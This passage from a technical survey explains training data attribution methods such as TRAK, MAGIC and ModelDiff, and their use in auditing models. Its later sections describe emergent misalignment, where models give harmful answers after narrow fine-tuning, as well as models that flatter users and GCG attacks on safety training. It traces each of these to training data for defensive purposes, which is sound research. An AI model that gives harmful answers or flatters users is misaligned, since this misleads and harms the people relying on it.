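where the $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues of the unprojected matrix. An eigenvalue much larger than $\lambda$ counts as nearly 1 and a much smaller one as nearly 0. With eigenvalues 100, 10, 0.1 and 0.01 and $\lambda = 1$, the effective dimension is 2.0 instead of 4. The eigenvalues of real networks fall off quickly, so the saving can be large. The guarantee is for the regularized scores, though, and these may themselves differ from the effects of retraining.

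Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, measured each approximation's error against the true effect of removing one training example. They compared two extreme cases: a target identical to that example, where the effect should be large, and a target unrelated to the training data, where it should be small.

Linearization caused errors as large as the effects themselves, so it can get the size of an effect badly wrong and change the exact ranking of the training examples. But the errors are large only where the true effects are large, so influential examples still stand out. The leave-one-out formula adds almost no error, at least in its full form with the weights and the denominator.

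Projection is more dangerous because it shrinks large effects faster than small ones. If it shortens gradients from $d$ numbers to $k$, effects in the identical case shrink in proportion to $k/d$, but the upper bound for the unrelated case shrinks only in proportion to $\sqrt{k/d}$. Cutting the length to a hundredth can thus make the large effects 100 times smaller and the small ones only 10 times smaller. In a simulation with 200 parameters and three classes, Tong and colleagues divided the 5th percentile of effects in the identical case by the 95th percentile in the unrelated case. A ratio above 1 means the two groups are almost completely separate.

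| Scores | Ratio |
|---|---|
| True effects | 1.66 |
| After linearization | 1.49 |
| After the leave-one-out formula | 1.49 |
| Projected to 75% of the parameters | 1.42 |
| Projected to 50% | 1.11 |
| Projected to 25% | 0.89 |
| Projected to 10% | 0.42 |

In practice, people project much further than this. For a network with 10 million parameters, a length of 4,000 is 0.04% of the original. But the main proofs assume fewer parameters than training examples, and most deep networks have far more, so this table doesn't show that TRAK fails. Tong and colleagues also ran experiments on CIFAR-10 and found the same general pattern. Their results fit well with the 2023 evaluation, in which TRAK found the most influential examples but agreed poorly with datamodels on the rest.

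TRAK's simplified formula probably distorts the size of its predictions more than their order. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2026) studies logistic regression with normally distributed inputs. When a single example is removed, the influence function's typical error is about the square root of the number of parameters times that of the full leave-one-out formula. Influence functions also tend to underestimate the effects of removal. If they underestimate by a similar factor for most examples, the LDS hardly changes, because it depends only on the order of the predictions.

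### Differentiating through the whole training run

MAGIC, by Ilyas and Engstrom, avoids both the linearized network and the projection. It gives every training example a weight, where 1 means that the example is present and 0 that it is absent, and treats the final output as a function $f(w)$ of all the weights. It then computes the exact derivative of this function and uses it to predict the output for other weights:

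$$\hat f(w) = f(\mathbf{1}) + \nabla_w f(\mathbf{1})^\top (w - \mathbf{1})$$

Training is a long sequence of small updates, so the chain rule gives the derivative. The algorithm starts from the target's loss on the final model and goes backward through the updates. At each one, it computes how the examples in that batch affected the final loss, then adds up these contributions at the end. This requires every intermediate state of the model in reverse order. Storing them all would take too much memory, so the algorithm stores a few and recomputes the others.

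To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training data and retrained. On CIFAR-10, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, on examples of instructions and answers. MAGIC scored 0.97 on this task, while TRAK and EK-FAC, a more elaborate influence function, did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss, whereas the other methods' predictions were off by orders of magnitude.

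This comparison favors MAGIC because the test fixes the random seed, while TRAK predicts the average over many seeds. Even a perfect prediction of that average could miss what happens in one particular run. The test shows that MAGIC is much better at explaining a given model, but the gap may be smaller for predicting how the next training run will turn out.

One of MAGIC's main limits is that it needs a separate backward pass for each target, which takes three to five times as long as training the model. On CIFAR-10, a pass takes about 15 minutes on one A100 GPU, so attributing all 10,000 test images would take about 104 days. TRAK takes 20 to 100 times as long as MAGIC for one target, but its running time hardly grows with the number of targets, so it becomes faster than MAGIC somewhere between 20 and 100 targets.

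MAGIC also requires smooth training, where a small change in the weights doesn't change the derivative sharply. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and finding a smooth version can take work. One workaround is to differentiate only through the steps after the first few hundred, but then the scores leave out the effect of data used in those early steps. Finally, MAGIC extrapolates linearly from the full dataset, so its predictions become less accurate as more data is removed.

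### Many targets and long training runs

In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (September 2026), Chen, Golubovic and colleagues reduced the computation needed to handle many targets. Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass can compute the scores for any weighted combination of targets. They choose a small number of combinations, run an additional forward pass through training for each, and estimate each target's scores from the results.

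Using fewer backward passes greatly reduces accuracy. For 500 CIFAR-10 targets, with 1% of the data removed, full MAGIC had an LDS of 0.91. SPELL, the better of their two methods, scored 0.34 with 50 backward passes instead of 500, and 0.45 with 100. On a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, SPELL scored 0.39 and 0.55, compared with 0.995 for full MAGIC. SPELL beat the other practical ways of choosing combinations that they tried, but most of MAGIC's advantage disappears with so few passes.

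Long training runs are a more serious problem. In *MathaMAGICal* (November 2026), Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues applied MAGIC to a language model with 86 million parameters that they trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. The derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each backward step. Over 30,518 steps, this compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰. The largest number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 10³⁸, so 45% of the scores were not finite. Limiting the size of the derivative made the scores finite but not accurate. The LDS was 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another, close to chance in a test with only 12 subsets per seed.

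MAGIC worked much better over short stretches of training. On a model with 152 million parameters, Lee and colleagues started from saved checkpoints and attributed only the next 100 steps. The LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99 in all four stretches they tested. On the smaller model, the LDS fell to −0.08 when they extended a stretch to 400 steps, but they also changed the batch size. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) also found that the error of related step-by-step methods depends on the length of the run and the learning rate, but it did not analyze MAGIC.

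Even accurate scores for one training run barely predict the scores for another. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, the rankings correlated at 0.09 or less. In principle, averaging MAGIC scores over many seeds gives the average effect that TRAK estimates. But if the scores from two runs typically correlate at 0.05, it would take about 80 runs for their average to correlate at 0.9 with the true average.

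Patterns across whole types of data were more stable. Across runs, worked arithmetic examples and simple arithmetic facts were more than twice as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the data overall. They were just as overrepresented among the most harmful 5%, so a type of data can have a strong effect even if its individual blocks aren't consistently useful. When Lee and colleagues removed all the worked examples from a later stage of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of random data.

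### Using small models to explain large ones

To save compute, a large model's predictions can be attributed using scores from a much smaller model. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) tested this with TRAK on image networks of different widths, using the scores from each size to predict the outputs of the largest networks after retraining. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the scores came from networks 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, it fell sharply only when the networks were more than 1,000 times smaller.

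The same researchers trained language models of several sizes on ten different datasets and compared their losses on six tests. Changing the dataset generally affected models with 57 million parameters in much the same way as models with 760 million, even though the smaller models used 175 times less compute. This was true even on some tests where the small models did no better than guessing. The smallest models, with 40 million parameters and 370 times less compute, were reliable on four of the tests but much less so on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering tests.

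Model size mattered more when choosing training data for a large model. Data selected using a smaller model always beat random data, but the benefit began to shrink once the smaller model used only about a quarter of the large model's compute. An LDS of 0.21 leaves most of the variation in the large networks' outputs unexplained. Khaddaj and colleagues warn that more accurate methods may carry over less well between sizes, because they could pick up effects that TRAK misses and that differ between small and large models.

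## Use in auditing: comparing training methods and finding the data behind a behaviour

Two models can be equally accurate and still rely on different features of their inputs. *ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) uses datamodels to find such differences without first having to guess one, such as a greater reliance on texture, and test for it. The method compares learning algorithms instead of single models, so random variation between training runs doesn't count as a difference. It assumes that algorithms relying on different features will also rely on different training examples. For example, a model that recognizes cats by their fur should depend on training images with similar fur, while one that recognizes them by shape should depend on images of cats in similar poses.

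### How ModelDiff works

1. Fit datamodels for both learning algorithms on the same training set. Each test image then has two lists of weights over the same training examples.
2. Normalize each list to length 1, so that only the relative sizes of the weights matter.
3. For each test image, subtract from the first list its projection onto the second. This leaves the part of the first algorithm's reliance on the data that the second doesn't share.
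4. Run principal component analysis on what remains for all the test images. Each resulting direction is a weighted combination of training examples that matters much more to the first algorithm.
5. Look at the test images that align most closely with each direction, and identify a feature they share.
6. Design an edit that adds this feature to any image, and measure how it changes the predictions of models from both algorithms.

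For lists of length 1, the subtraction in step 3 is

$$\theta^{(1\setminus 2)} = \theta^{(1)} - \big(\theta^{(1)}\cdot\theta^{(2)}\big)\,\theta^{(2)}$$

Suppose there are only two training images, a spider on a web and a spider on a leaf. For one test image, their weights are (0.8, 0.6) under the first algorithm and (0, 1) under the second. The dot product of these vectors is 0.6, so the remainder is (0.8, 0.6) − 0.6 × (0, 1) = (0.8, 0). This leaves only the first algorithm's reliance on the spider on a web. Swapping the two algorithms finds features that the second uses and the first doesn't.

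Shah and colleagues also check that each direction $u$ separates the algorithms before anyone looks at the images. If $\Theta^{(1)}$ and $\Theta^{(2)}$ are the two tables of weights, with one row per test image, they compute

$$\Delta(u) = \lVert\Theta^{(1)}u\rVert^2 - \lVert\Theta^{(2)}u\rVert^2$$

If the datamodels were perfect, reweighting the training set along $u$ would provably change the first algorithm's outputs by $\Delta(u)$ more than the second's, on average. The method can find differences that predictions alone don't reveal, since it gave similar directions when applied only to test images on which both algorithms made the same prediction.

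### Three case studies

The first case study compared training with and without data augmentation (randomly cropping and flipping the training images). The models classified animals in Living17, a dataset drawn from ImageNet. The second compared models pre-trained on ImageNet with models trained from scratch on Waterbirds, where the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. The third used CIFAR-10 to compare a low learning rate and large batches (0.02 and 1,024 images per batch) with a high learning rate and small batches (0.1 and 256).

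| Algorithms compared (test accuracy) | Edit | Class | Change in confidence, first algorithm | Second algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With augmentation (89%), without (81%) | Spider web | Spider | +11 to +15 | +1 |
| | Yellow polka dots | Salamander | +14 | +2 |
| Pre-trained (89.1%), from scratch (63.9%) | Yellow patch | Landbird | −2 to −4 | +9 to +12 |
| | Human face | Landbird | +3 to +4 | −1 to 0 |
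| Small steps (89%), large steps (93%) | Black-and-white patch | Dog | +11 to +14 | +8 to +9 |
| | Two bright rectangles | Truck | +5.5 to +7 | +1.5 to +2 |

The changes are in percentage points. The ranges cover differing figures within the paper, which vary partly because the edits differ in strength. For the spider web, the change is 11 points in the text, 13 in a caption and 15 in the introduction.

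These results are useful to an auditor because they show that the more accurate training algorithm can also produce models that rely more on misleading cues. Augmentation raised accuracy by eight points but made models more likely to predict "spider" when an image contained a web. Pre-training removed the reliance on yellow but introduced a small reliance on human faces. The dog result is the weakest because both kinds of model responded strongly to the patch.

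The final test directly measures how an edit affects real models, so its result holds even if the datamodels are inaccurate. But it doesn't prove that the edit isolates the intended feature. For example, laying a web over a whole photograph also changes its texture and contrast. The test also covers only the features that someone thought to try.

A person still has to choose the feature by inspection, which isn't always easy. CIFAR-10 images are so small that Shah and colleagues couldn't see a clear feature in the dog pictures. They went back to the datamodels and found black-and-white training images from other classes that influenced predictions on these dogs only under the small-step settings. They also tried using CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to caption the groups in the Waterbirds study. It produced "yellow", "canary" and "lemon" for one group and "florists", "florist"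 and "faces" for the other, so someone still had to pick the right word.

Fitting two sets of datamodels takes the most computation. Shah and colleagues got similar groups with a tenth of the trained models. Park and colleagues repeated the augmentation study with TRAK scores and found similar features with a hundredth of the computation.

### Supporting text and causal text

Comparing algorithms shows what kinds of features a model relies on. Auditors may also want to know which training examples taught a model one particular thing. The most direct check is to remove those examples and retrain the model. Park and colleagues did this for two kinds of model besides the classifiers described earlier.

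The first was a CLIP model trained on MS COCO, a collection of photographs with captions. CLIP turns images and captions into vectors, and training pulls matching pairs together. Within each batch, the model in effect solves two classification problems, finding the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. Park and colleagues could therefore apply TRAK to the sum of the two log-odds. For each of 100 image-caption pairs, they removed the 400 training examples with the highest TRAK scores, less than 0.5% of the data, and retrained ten times. The cosine similarity between the image and its caption fell by 0.36 on average. Removing the 400 nearest neighbors by CLIP's measure of similarity lowered it by only 0.11, and removing the examples TracIn scored highest had no significant effect. In one case, the nearest neighbor, a picture of a polar bear, had a negative TRAK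 score, meaning that it made the pair harder for the model to learn.

The second experiment used mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters. Park and colleagues fine-tuned it on short texts that other researchers had labeled with the facts they state. For each fact the model learned, an attribution method should rank the texts stating that fact near the top. They scored each method by its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a correct text always comes first and 0.5 if the first correct text is always second. TRAK scored 0.42 and TracIn 0.09, but BM25, a standard keyword search that doesn't use the model, scored 0.77.

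Retraining gave the opposite result. The researchers removed texts relevant to 50 questions that the model had answered correctly and averaged the results over eight models.

| Texts removed | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highest TRAK scores | 34% |
| Most similar according to BM25 | 10% |
| All texts labeled as stating the fact | 12% |

A text *supports* an answer if a reader could use it to check the answer, and *causes* the answer if the model would have answered differently without it. A model might name the country with the largest pyramid by combining "The largest pyramid is in Giza" with "Giza is a city in Egypt", though neither text states the full fact. It might also learn to call a person from Korea "Korean" from a sentence about Bulgarians. Errors in the labels may explain part of the gap between supporting and causal texts, but Park and colleagues doubt that they explain all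 of it. Keyword search is the better way to find a citation for an answer, but changing the answer requires finding the texts that caused it.

The same split appears in much larger models. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched more than 160 billion tokens of pretraining text for examples that influenced a model with 8 billion parameters. Their gradient-based method was best at finding influential text, but BM25 was still better at finding text that states the fact. Some of the influential texts only reinforced general expectations, such as which names are common. The two kinds of text overlapped more as models grew and trained on more data, so the distinction may matter less for the largest models.

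### Tracing misbehavior to fine-tuning data

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model on bad data from one narrow area, such as code with security holes, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This effect, called *emergent misalignment*, is a hard test for data attribution because the training examples may share no words or topics with the harmful answers.

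Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, started from a weakness of ordinary influence functions, which can latch onto incidental wording in the target example. One harmful answer about revenge also mentioned identity checks and free speech laws, and the training data with the most influence on it concerned topics like legal terms and tax relief. Concept Influence therefore traces an internal signal instead of the wording:

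$$I_v(z_i) = \nabla_\theta\big(v^\top a(z)\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_i)$$

Here $a(z)$ is the activity in one layer of the model when it processes the target, and $v$ is a direction in that activity that represents a trait such as "evil". The rest of the formula is the usual influence function, with EK-FAC used to approximate the Hessian $H$. The researchers also tested a much simpler score, the Vector Filter, $v^\top a(z_i)$, which measures the strength of the trait in the training example itself and requires no gradients.

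Concept Influence and the Vector Filter were tested on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on four datasets that each mixed good and bad examples equally. After the highest-scoring examples were removed and the models retrained, another language model rated their answers for "evil". Concept Influence separated harmful from harmless data better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The Vector Filter did well when the training data resembled the test questions, but it sometimes failed completely when the bad data consisted of mistakes in math problems. The Vector Filter was also about 20 times faster, scoring 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence, which also needs time to prepare the Hessian.

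The simple Vector Filter worked best on real data. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on OASST1, a public set of conversations with an assistant, raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that the filter rated safest gave the same 67 with an "evil" score of 0.8. The differences in "evil" score are small, but they suggest that auditors should try this fast method first.

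### Which bad examples matter most

When half of the data is harmless, a method can do well just by telling good examples from bad. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, removed this shortcut by fine-tuning only on bad advice, with about 5,900 examples each for cars, careers and education. They compared EK-FAC influence functions with a simpler method that compresses gradients by random projection, as TRAK does, and takes their cosine similarity without TRAK's matrix inverse. Their baseline was WildGuard, a harmful-text classifier that doesn't use the model's internals. They retrained 12 times for each condition, with different initial parameters and data orders.

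When the researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on all the bad career advice, about 45% of the model's answers to 44 test questions were misaligned. The table shows what happened when they removed a fifth of the examples.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential (EK-FAC) | About 40% |
| Least influential (EK-FAC) | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful (WildGuard) | No significant change |
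| Least harmful (WildGuard) | About 47% |

The projected gradients did nearly as well as EK-FAC on all three topics, which is encouraging for TRAK, although neither this study nor Kowal and colleagues tested TRAK itself. When the researchers trained on one tenth of the data at a time, more influential tenths generally produced more misalignment, even between the extremes. The misalignment rate was about 20 points higher for the top tenth than for a random tenth, and about 20 points lower for the bottom tenth. Part of this gap may come from how well the model learned the bad advice, since training on the least influential fifth also made it give bad career advice less often.

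In another test, half of the advice was good. WildGuard identified the bad examples almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. (AUC is the probability that a random bad example gets a higher score than a random good one.) But removing the examples EK-FAC picked led to slightly less misalignment than removing WildGuard's. Like the mT5 experiment, this shows that a method can be better at finding the data behind a behaviour even if it is worse at matching human labels.

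Paulo and colleagues couldn't explain what makes an example influential. In one of the most influential examples, the advice to a would-be digital marketer was to avoid courses and post on social media at random. One of the least influential suggested preparing for a sales job by reading about negotiation and watching films about sales. The influential examples tended to be more obviously wrong and more overconfident, but choosing examples by these qualities worked less well than choosing them by influence.

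In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) found a similar pattern in single words. They scored each word of a set of bad medical advice by how much fine-tuning raised its probability. In a Llama model, the highest-scoring words were less often medical terms than words of unwarranted certainty, such as "completely" and "safe". They then fine-tuned a new, smaller model on the same text but ignored the loss on the top 40% of words. Misaligned answers fell from 8.6% to 0.4%, compared with 8.0% when they ignored a random 40%. Results were similar for a Qwen model, though its scores for the confident words mostly reflected how rare those words were. They used only one training run per condition, and the comparison with random words isn't entirely fair because the top words carry more of the training loss.

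### From test cases to real datasets

The largest of these applications is *Follow the Gradient*, by Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026). They first compared the gradients of insecure and secure code with the gradients of harmful answers from models trained on the insecure code. The insecure code's gradients were more similar to those of the harmful answers, with an AUC of 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. They then scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. To make this possible, they used only the last four blocks of the network and dropped the correction for curvature.

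Removing the fifth of the Tulu 3 dataset that was most similar to unsafe answers reduced the success rate of GCG, an automated attack on a model's safety training, by up to 22%. Removing data this way worked better than asking a language model to pick out unsafe examples. Much of the removed data looked harmless, such as failed attempts to use software tools and arithmetic problems written as stories.

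Not every behavior has a small set of examples behind it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an attempt to filter a model's preference data, which pairs better answers with worse ones, so that the model would stop flattering users. The researchers ranked the pairs by how closely the difference in the model's internal activity between the two answers matched the change that training had produced. Removing 30,000 examples with this method had earlier reduced a different unwanted behavior by 63%, but removing 60,000 had no effect on the flattery. They concluded that the cause was probably spread thinly across the data. The ranking may also have been wrong, and the removal could have failed for either reason.

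### How far methods agree

If all attribution methods ranked training examples the same way, an auditor could use the fastest one. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods, not including TRAK, on seven language models and five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal activity, text embeddings from other models, or overlapping words.

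When methods were grouped by the kind of information they used, they agreed moderately well within groups and little across them. In one test, Schoenegger and Roth used one method's scores to predict which of two training examples another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within a group, and across groups it exceeded 65% only between embeddings and word overlap. Even within the gradient group, simple gradient similarity and an influence function had almost no rank correlation on average, although each method's scores predicted the other's rankings well. The test also counts a reversed ranking as predictable, so the two methods probably agree on some targets and rank examples in opposite orders on others.

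Schoenegger and Roth didn't retrain any models to check the scores, so their results don't show which method is right. Paulo and colleagues did retrain models, and found that gradient similarity and influence functions were about equally good at filtering data, though they used a different approximation of the Hessian. Two methods can therefore disagree about most of a dataset and still be equally useful for choosing what to remove.

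### What an auditor needs

Every method here requires the training data. Keyword search and WildGuard require nothing else. The Vector Filter also requires access to the model's internal activity, and TRAK and influence functions require its weights to compute gradients. Datamodels don't require the weights, but they do require running the training procedure thousands of times. An outside auditor who can only query the model can document its behaviour but can't use any of these methods to trace the cause.

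The auditor also needs enough computing power to retrain, because attribution scores are predictions. To confirm them, the auditor removes the suspected examples, retrains several times, and compares the results with those from removing the same number of random examples. Repetition matters when the effect is as small as the five points in the career-advice experiment. This is feasible for fine-tuning on a few thousand examples but not for pretraining a large model. In that case, the auditor can retrain a smaller model and hope that the result carries over. Khaddaj and colleagues found that it often does for image networks of different sizes. But Paulo and colleagues found that scores from one language model were usually less effective at filtering data for another, and that on some topics the two models' rankings were negatively correlated.
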